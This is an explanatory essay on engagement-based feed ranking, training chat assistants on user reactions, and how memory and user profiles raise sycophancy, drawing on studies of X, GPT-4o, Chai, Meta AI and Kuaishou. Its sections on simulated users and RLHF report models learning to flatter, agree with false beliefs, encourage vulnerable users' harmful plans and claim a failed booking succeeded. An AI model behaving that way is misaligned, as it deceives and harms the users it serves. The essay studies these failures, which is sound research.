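X published the scoring weights on August 13, in a release that made the public code about 10 to 15 times larger. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether posts break its rules, because it feared that spammers would exploit them. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers with early access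 trained and ran Phoenix themselves. This shows that the code works, but not that the live feed uses the same code and settings.

*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide, lists several things the release still lacks, including the live model's parameters, the ads auction and the method for assembling a user's history. Outsiders can now see how much X values a reply compared with a like, but to explain a particular person's feed they would also need the live model's estimate of how likely that person is to reply to a given post, which they still can't see.

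The new weights are also easy to misread because they multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, says that copying a post's link is worth 40 times as much as a like. But if a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like adds five times as much to the score. A single ratio also leaves out most of the formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post.

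### A worked example with old weights

Twitter's 2023 formula had fewer parts. According to PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media software, the weights Twitter published that April included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. These are not X's current weights.

Suppose post A is a photo of a friend's new allotment, and post B is a provocative claim about cyclists. The model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking A, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. For B, the chances are 4%, 4% and 0.05%.

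A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 − 369 × 0.0001 = 0.148
B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.04 − 369 × 0.0005 = 0.376

Post B ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. Nearly all of its positive score comes from the predicted reply. The formula gives a reply the same credit whether it is a thank-you, an insult or a correction of a false claim.

A report cancels out 738 likes or about 27 replies. Reports are so rare that the weight has to be large to have any effect. B stays ahead until its report probability reaches about 0.11%, or one report for every 900 people who see it.

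The result depends just as much on the reply weight. With the same predictions, A would win if a reply counted less than about 5.9. Twitter seems to have changed this weight soon after publishing it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an early analysis from CSMaP at New York University, values a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet. With a like at 0.5, a reply would count 27, twice the figure in the April list, and B would lead by 0.916 to 0.283. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms often adjust such weights and that Twitter had already updated the file once.

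### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how this kind of ranking changed people's feeds. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also rated the political leaning and the hostility towards the other side.

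The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also worsened readers' opinions of those opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Across all tweets, political or not, the ranked feed made readers feel more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

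The participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, though this finding doesn't extend to the ranked feed as a whole. Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the collected tweets that each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have shown people more political content they already agreed with.

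The team had registered its main hypotheses in advance, and labels from GPT-4 gave broadly similar results to the readers' own ratings of the tweets. Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds differed in more than the order of posts, because only the ranked feed could include posts from accounts the reader didn't follow. X has since replaced the ranking model, so the size of these effects may be different now.

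### The dispute over engagement

Critics of engagement-based ranking argue that many reactions are too quick to reflect what people value. Someone may stop at a hostile post because it is alarming and reply because it is wrong. Both reactions count in favour of showing more posts like it. Milli and colleagues describe research suggesting that quick, passive behaviour such as lingering is especially likely to reflect cognitive biases, which a model trained on that behaviour would reproduce.

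The counterargument is that platforms can still learn a lot about what people want from their engagement. People tend to finish videos they enjoy and ignore posts that bore them. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time there with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. They could have spent some of that extra time on posts they were glad to see.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose a post's engagement is E = V + H, where V is how much the reader values it and H is its power to hold attention for other reasons, such as anger. E, V and H are each measured as a difference from the average post. If V and H both follow bell curves, posts with engagement E have an average value of

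E × (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_H) / (σ_V² + σ_H² + 2ρσ_Vσ_H)

where σ_V and σ_H are the standard deviations of V and H, and ρ is the correlation between them. If V and H vary equally and independently, posts with four points more engagement than average have two points more value and two points more H. Ranking by engagement then gives people better posts and also more that merely hold their attention. But if H varies twice as much as V and their correlation is −0.5, engagement says nothing about value. With a stronger negative correlation, the most engaging posts are worse than average.

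The answer may therefore depend on the kind of content. Cookery videos could be close to the first case. Political tweets in 2023 may have been closer to the second, because ranking by engagement did not select tweets that people said they preferred.

Asking people directly produces far less data than recording their behavior. If every participant in Milli and colleagues' study rated 20 tweets once, they would produce about 16,000 ratings. Kuaishou collects 18 billion training examples a day, which is more than 16,000 every tenth of a second. Most posts on a large platform would never get a survey answer. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, and they may describe the feed they think they should want.

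Questions about single posts miss another part of what people value. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They also considered the balance of the whole feed and what other people should see. People may find a post worth reading but not want to see it repeatedly, and their views on what others should see don't fully show what they want in their own feed.

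Another study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people choose which values their feed should promote, using a language model to label the values in posts. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the platform's engagement ranking. This is evidence that engagement misses something people care about, but it doesn't show that engagement is useless. The new ranking was based on the values a post expressed, so it could rank a post with admirable values highly even if the subject bored the reader.

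Some effects may not appear in either signal. According to a summary in *Notable links* (2026), people who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Their views did not change back after the algorithm was switched off. A user could enjoy such a feed and recommend it in a survey without noticing this influence.

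Negative weights are a partial remedy because they let users correct the ranking themselves. Twitter's high weight on negative feedback was welcome, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, because people could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. But this works only if people use those controls, and someone who reads angry posts for an hour and regrets it afterwards may never tap "not interested" on any of them.

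### What a better content model changes

A model that understands posts better can predict reactions more accurately, which helps with whatever objective the platform has chosen. Suppose post B, the claim about cyclists, is a minute old, and a ranker with no reactions to learn from gives it a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.118, below the allotment photo's 0.148. A language model then classifies the post as likely to start an argument, and the ranker raises the chance of a reply to 4% and of a report to 0.05%. These more accurate predictions raise the provocative post's score to 0.376, which puts it above the photo.

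If the platform ranked posts by whether users would say they want more like them, the same insight could lower this post's rank. The language model's analysis of the post would be equally accurate in both cases. The choice of which reactions to reward also matters when developers use people's reactions to train an assistant's wording.

Better content models make other objectives more practical. Milli and colleagues' study used GPT-4 to label how angry or hostile posts were, which shows that a language model can estimate this without asking a reader each time. But a hostility label affects the ranking only if the platform gives it a weight or uses it to predict something the score already rewards. If the score rewards replies and hostile posts get many of them, the label may help the ranker find more hostile posts to promote.

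## Training the wording on user reactions

Training an assistant on people's reactions changes the sentences it writes, whereas rewarding reactions in a feed affects which existing posts people see.

### Why agreement earns reward

For any single request, the ideal result of preference training, with its penalty for drifting from the original model, has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

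The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every possible answer and divides each by the total. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the reward can move the model further.

Take the man who wants an assistant to check his café plan, and suppose it can give only two answers. The candid one points out the missing rent, and the agreeable one praises the plan. The original model gives the candid answer 70% of the time. Users like the candid answer 60% of the time and the agreeable one 70% of the time, and the developer uses these rates as the rewards. With β = 0.1, the calculation is

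candid: 0.7 × exp(0.6 / 0.1) = 0.7 × 403 = 282
agreeable: 0.3 × exp(0.7 / 0.1) = 0.3 × 1,097 = 329

The probability of the agreeable answer rises from 30% to about 54%, or to 76% with β = 0.05. Most users in this example like the candid answer, and the original model usually gave it, but a ten-point difference in approval is enough that the trained model gives it less than half the time. With β = 0.05, the share of answers that users like rises only from 63% to 68%, so a team that tracked only this share would see a modest improvement.

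*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result (its β is the inverse of the one used here). Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than the correcting ones. The rate of agreement after training also depends on the rate before it. If the original model praised the café plan only once in 1,000 times, training with β = 0.05 would raise that to about seven times in 1,000.

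Strong training can also favour agreement when agreeing answers score worse on average. Suppose every candid answer scores 0.6, while nine out of ten agreeable answers score 0.5 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 0.9, for an average of 0.54. With β = 1, the share of agreeable answers falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 50%, because training heavily favours the charming answer. A short trial run could therefore look safe even though longer or stronger training would make the model more sycophantic.

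According to Shapira and colleagues, sycophancy in a reward model trained on raters' choices depends on how raters compare agreeing answers with correcting ones, and lopsided results count for more than narrow ones. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the reward model gives correction a slightly higher average score because the near-unanimous result outweighs the nine narrow ones. A mild preference for agreement among raters therefore doesn't always produce a reward model that favors agreement.

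The team tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged an assistant's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score. When the team then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward models usually favoured correction, but on a large minority of questions, training an assistant on their scores would push it towards the user's mistake.

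### Ratings, buttons and time

Approval of an assistant's answers can come from paid raters or from users. Raters compare two answers, usually to someone else's question and with written guidelines. Users can give a thumbs-up to answers to their own questions. Time spent measures engagement and doesn't require anyone to give an opinion.

A hurried rater and the café owner himself may both approve of the praise. Training on time spent might favour either answer, since the owner could spend an hour happily discussing the menu or arguing about the rent. A correction would score poorly on this measure if it was so clear that he closed the app and phoned the landlord.

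Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person writes the request and judges the answer, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. A rater who doesn't share the user's misconception has less reason to reward an answer that repeats it. If this is right, training on thumbs-up data should produce more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, but they did not test this conjecture.

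### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this kind in a live product involved thumbs-up data. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

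OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Later that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

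The tilt formula shows how this can happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI has not published its rewards or their weights. Suppose the main reward gives the candid answer to the café owner 0.70 and the agreeable one 0.65. With β = 0.05 and the same original model, training on this reward alone lowers the agreeable answer's share from 30% to 14%. If the developer then gives half the weight to thumbs-up rates, which are 60% for the candid answer and 70% for the agreeable one, the combined reward favours the agreeable answer by 0.025, and its share rises from 30% to 41%.

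Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline tests of the model's chat performance, personality and skills such as maths and coding generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. It decided to launch the update because of the positive test results, despite the expert testers' impressions.

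Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the results it looks at in A/B tests, and it had just added the same feedback to training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training rewards flattery, which then also improves the test results.

The two accounts don't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To measure the contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same update without that signal and compare the two versions. The accounts also neither support nor rule out the common claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep people chatting. They mention usage patterns only as something the company examines in A/B tests, but they don't list every training reward.

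### From Chai's companions to Meta AI

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, openly optimised for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how it did this without changing the chatbot itself. A language model fine-tuned on novels wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to show. Chai trained the reward model on logs of earlier conversations to predict whether users would keep talking after a reply and whether they would press a button to get a different one.

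In a 30-day live test, the team compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one. The table shows the relative changes.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The figures for returning users have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest people, so training for conversation length and training for retention can lead to different replies, though both measure engagement. Asking for another reply is closer to disapproval than to engagement, and avoiding replies that people rejected did more for retention than prolonging the chat.

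Explicit ratings were less useful to Chai, partly because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy or flattery, so people may have stayed because the replies were funnier or because they were more flattering. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results.

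Chai's team also planned to use its reward model to retrain the chatbot. Two years later, a team at Meta reported doing this with a different signal, the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. The team then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards at once. The rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3) came from raters' judgements, and the predicted heart was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

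In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the larger gain amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The change in wording was easier to notice, as the replies became more positive and bubbly. When the team optimized too strongly for the reward, the model kept ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned to say goodbye because users often send a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation.

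The paper's detailed results show that scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although its introduction says that training raised the rate of hearts while maintaining both. Helpfulness fell further when hearts were given the larger weight. The heart model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request.

Engagement influenced this experiment indirectly, because the team chose hearts as the reward partly for their correlation with retention. Retention itself was not a reward. When hearts were ten percentage points more common on a new user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, since people who enjoy the assistant from the start probably send more hearts and also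 come back more. Meta AI has since moved to Muse Spark, and the experiment doesn't show how Meta trained that model.

### Kuaishou's notifications

A push notification has to recommend a video and also persuade someone to open it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PushDualGen*, describe a model at Kuaishou that learns both tasks together. It reads a user's history, writes the semantic ID of a video and can then write the notification text. Training minimises

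L = L_ID + λ · L_text

where each part is the usual loss for predicting the next token and λ sets the weight of the text. The examples come from notifications that people clicked, so a single reaction determines both which videos and which wording the model imitates.

Training a model on the texts people click can favour clickbait even without a reward model. Suppose a platform sends two notifications equally often for similar videos. "Three calf exercises for runners" gets clicks from 2% of people, and "Runners, stop making this calf mistake" gets clicks from 3%. The second will supply 60% of the training examples. If the model then writes notifications of each kind in the same proportions as its training examples, the second kind will supply 69% of the next round's examples and 77% of the round after that.

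Kuaishou's live system avoids this loop because it doesn't use the generated text, which Lin and colleagues call a "skippable explanation" for the recommendation. Instead, the model's 20 best IDs help an embedding search find videos. The recommendation and the wording share a training objective, but the live results concern only the recommendation.

Those results come from a 14-day test on 15% of the platform's traffic, about 150 million users. Clicks rose 0.43%. The share of videos that people properly watched after clicking rose from 64.5% to 69.9%, and the dislike rate fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. If the system had been luring people to videos they didn't want, the watch share would probably have fallen and the dislike rate risen. But the team did not measure how accurate the generated texts were or how many were clickbait. Someone may watch a video to the end after a misleading notification,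 especially if they are waiting for the promised mistake.

The documented uses of people's reactions in these four products are:

| Product | Reaction | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | An added training reward, also checked in A/B tests |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Usage patterns | A measure in A/B tests |
| Meta AI, 2025 experiment | Rater preference | Training rewards for helpfulness and safety |
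| Meta AI, 2025 experiment | Hearts | An added training reward |
| Chai, 2023 | Continued conversations, requests for another reply, stars | Choosing among several replies |
| Kuaishou notifications, 2026 | Clicks | Training the model on IDs and text |

### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on real people to see whether it learns to encourage their drug use. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate the users instead. They let a safety-trained eight-billion-parameter Llama model talk to the simulated users, trained it on their positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process over several rounds.

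The team tested four situations. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users wanted approval for harmful plans, and the model learned to give it. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the dangers. In the last situation, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

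At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so the team repeated that experiment with a mixed population in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A simplified calculation shows why. If the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement and all others approve only of sensible advice, a model that always gives sensible advice gets 98% approval, one that always encourages gets 2%, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100%. The developer gains only two percentage points of approval, and nearly every conversation a tester might check looks fine.

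This kind of targeting requires information about the user. A model trained on ratings from anonymous raters can learn only what pleases raters on average. When a user gives a thumbs-up, the model's input included that user's words and perhaps their stored history, so training on these reactions can teach it what pleases different users.

Five months after this paper appeared, OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, which confirmed that training on user feedback could contribute to sycophancy in a real product. This was a different kind of failure, however, because the flattery was so widespread that users and the company noticed it within days, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes the model singling out vulnerable people.

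*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences to study competition for customers, votes and attention. Two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They were told to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, each of whom chose between two versions of a text. According to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, these personas came from films and included a bitter, washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

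The team trained the models to imitate the versions that won the majority vote. In one variant, the models were also trained to predict what the audience members thought of both texts. GPT-4o then compared new texts with their source material and flagged false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the variant with the added prediction task.

| Text and model | Won against the original model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
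|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The most quoted result is a 188.6% relative increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which is a rise of about three percentage points. Both models also used populist language more often in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

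Llama's social media posts are the exception, as they became both more popular with the audience and more accurate. This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction of change depends on whether falsehoods are overrepresented among the original model's most popular texts. Qwen's sales pitches also don't fit the idea of a bargain well, since misleading claims rose by 40% while the audience barely preferred the new pitches.

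Some of the paper's headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales figure comes from the Llama model that only imitated winning pitches, whose deceptive claims rose by 5.7%, while the 14% rise comes from the variant in the table. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The general pattern holds in most of the runs, but these pairs don't show the trade-off within any one model.

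El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches from the original and the trained Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the simulated result. This supports using a simulated audience to predict which pitch people would choose. It doesn't show that the misleading claims caused their preference, or that people would still be satisfied when the product arrived.

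Simulated users can show that a training method will find a weakness in people's reactions if the weakness exists, but not how many real users have it. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure in their experiment rather than estimating it. Real people may also become suspicious, complain to friends or stop using the product, and a rating after one or two messages doesn't capture any of this. A language model that plays a user may also favor different answers than people do, and the assistant may learn to give those answers. Measuring how sycophancy affects people therefore requires separate tests with real participants.

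### Warmth without a reward for approval

An assistant can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for pleasing users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations and had the assistant's replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies, using no ratings, clicks or other user reactions.

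On average, the warmer models had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap was 11 points when users also stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 points on the same questions without any personal remarks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on a cold, direct version of the same conversations, to check whether any further training would have done the same damage. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to three points higher. The warm style therefore seems to have caused most of the harm, rather than the extra training. The team didn't establish why. People often soften or omit corrections to be kind, and a model trained on their writing may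 associate warmth with softened or missing corrections.

A developer who trains only for tone can't assume that answers will stay as accurate, though warm answers don't have to be wrong. The results also suggest another way that rewarding hearts could reduce accuracy, since that training made Meta AI's replies more positive and bubbly. Han and colleagues didn't test this link. Standard tests of ability might not reveal the problem, because nearly all the warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics.

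## Adding memory and user profiles

Training on reactions changes how an assistant writes to everyone, while memory changes how it writes to one person without altering the model. The software does this by adding text about the user to the prompt.

### How personal data reaches an answer

The added text can come from several places:

- **Stored facts.** The assistant saves short notes from earlier chats, such as a nut allergy, and the software puts them into later prompts.
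- **Retrieved chats.** The software turns the new question into an embedding, searches past conversations for the closest passages and adds the best few.
- **A summary profile.** A language model reads the user's history in chunks and keeps updating a short description of the person.
- **Interests inferred from a feed.** The platform adds what it has concluded from the posts and ads the person viewed or interacted with.

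According to Engadget's *Meta AI will now use your Facebook and Instagram activity*, Meta AI remembers details from one-to-one chats and also draws on a user's age, gender and activity in Meta's apps. For example, it might suggest weekend outings based on the location on someone's Facebook profile and the Reels they have watched.

### One business plan, two prompts

Take the man with the café plan again. His plan shows a profit of £4,000 in the first year but leaves out three months' rent at £2,500 a month, so he would really lose £3,500. Without memory, the assistant receives only the plan and his question:

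*Is this plan ready to take to the bank?*

With memory, it receives one more sentence:

*About the user: left his job last month to open a café, which he has wanted to do for years.*
*Is this plan ready to take to the bank?*

The answer should be no in both cases, because resigning doesn't help him pay the rent. But the extra sentence should change some of the advice. He no longer has a salary to cover a loss, so the assistant could suggest part-time work or a later opening date and break the news more gently.

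The same sentence can also lead the model to flatter him. It might congratulate him on his courage, call the plan a strong start and mention "some costs to double-check" at the end. Everything in that answer could be true, and he might still go to the bank with the rent missing from his figures. A tester can detect this by running the prompt many times with and without the sentence about his job, and counting how often the answer states that the plan loses money. If the count is lower with the sentence, memory has made the assistant more sycophantic.

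### Agreement and mirrored politics

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with real conversations. The team, from MIT and Penn State University, recruited 38 students at 11 US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot their everyday questions, each in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and their conversations reached an average of about 34,000 tokens.

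The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short profile based on that conversation. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

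| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, so a profile would raise Gemini's rate from 30% to roughly 75%, not to 44%.

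A one-paragraph profile of the user affected three of the models more than the conversation it came from. This may be because the prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instruction. Sycophancy also rose when the team replaced a student's conversation with unrelated chats of the same length, by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of the 12-point rise for Gemini may therefore have nothing to do with the user.

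Political mirroring followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversation. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation alone made no significant difference. The models also guessed each student's politics. When the student rated the guess very accurate, explanations moved towards the student's views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with cases where the model couldn't guess. An assistant can therefore agree too readily with someone it knows little about, but it can mirror a person's politics only after working out what they are.

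### Lost options and lost balance

A profile can also change which possibilities an answer includes. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the PRISK framework. Each model answered with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved chats, or with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers wrote chats that were closely related to the question's subject but didn't help answer it.

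PRISK scores answers from 0 to 100 on three measures. On the first, 100 means that the answer contains no needless personal references. The second is the share of useful options that the answer includes. The third compares the answer with a general one and falls as the answer tilts towards the user's preference. These are the averages across the 13 models, calculated from the published scores:

| Measure | No context | Profile | Retrieved chats | Both |
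|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of needless personal references | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Useful options included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Balance | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The paper's headline figures of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% are the average falls, in points, from the first column to the last. The 61.7% means that the average balance score fell from 86.9 to 25.3, not that personalised models flattered people 61.7% more often or that 61.7% of their answers were sycophantic.

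A low score doesn't always mean a bad answer. In one test, a user with a pragmatist outlook and a dislike of German Idealism asked how to assess the philosopher Hegel, and GPT-5.4 answered from a pragmatist point of view. Some users would want that, but a student who needed a fair summary would not. Reversing the stated preference reversed the stance of 94.8% of answers, so the direction of the tilt clearly came from the profile.

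Leaving out options is harder to defend because the user can't tell what is missing. When Wang and colleagues asked about ways to earn extra income, answers for women leaned towards selling crafts, answers for people in poor health tended to leave out consulting, and young people got online surveys and small digital tasks. A feed can also narrow a person's choices, but someone scrolling through it knows there are more posts, while an assistant's list of five ideas can look complete.

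### Advice and debate

Personal information can also make a model less likely to accept what the user assumes. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared answers from nine models with and without an invented description of the user's background and personality. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality, so 50% means no difference.

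On personal advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. For instance, if a user known to be impatient asks how to make a colleague reply faster, the personalised answer may cast doubt on whether the colleague is slow at all. On moral conflicts, personalised answers were again warmer, but personalisation did not consistently change how they assigned blame.

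Debates, in which a model first argued for a position and the user then agreed or disagreed, showed the opposite pattern. Personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. The researchers also had one model, Qwen3 235B, defend its position over ten rounds of objections. It gave in significantly more often when the objections drew on invented personal experience, but not when it was only told the opponent's background. In a parallel test, such appeals to experience made it more likely to favour what the user wanted now over their long-term goal.

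Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, arguing that it uses personal details to diagnose the problem when it is an adviser and to find common ground when it is a peer. That is plausible, but the debates also gave the model a clear opinion to accommodate, while the advice questions often gave it only a problem. Questioning someone's assumptions also isn't always good advice. The impatient woman's colleague may be slow, and the profile may have led the model to blame her personality instead.

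### Why the results differ

A larger test by researchers at Meta helps reconcile these findings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited undue agreement and measured how often they failed to correct a claim when they should have. A profile that matched the user, placed directly before the message, raised this failure rate by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The matching profile raised the rate for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

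The matching profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding separated it from the message. The rate was then only 2.4 points above the baseline. The unrelated text alone lowered the rate by 1.5 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found increases with unrelated chats. The kind of text or the choice of models may explain the difference, since their chats dealt with factual information and writing tasks, and the two tests had only one model in common, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

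The size of the effect also depends on what the profile contains and what the model is told to do with it. PRISK's profiles often included an opinion on the subject of the question, and its balance score registers any tilt towards that opinion. The MIT and Penn State team told the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction and used random personalities, which gave the models less to agree with. A 45-point rise in one test and a 7-point rise in another therefore measure different things.

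The user's message can matter more than the profile. In the Meta team's test, which used no profiles, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time when they seemed open to it. If the café owner writes "please don't be negative", that request may do more harm than the note about his job.

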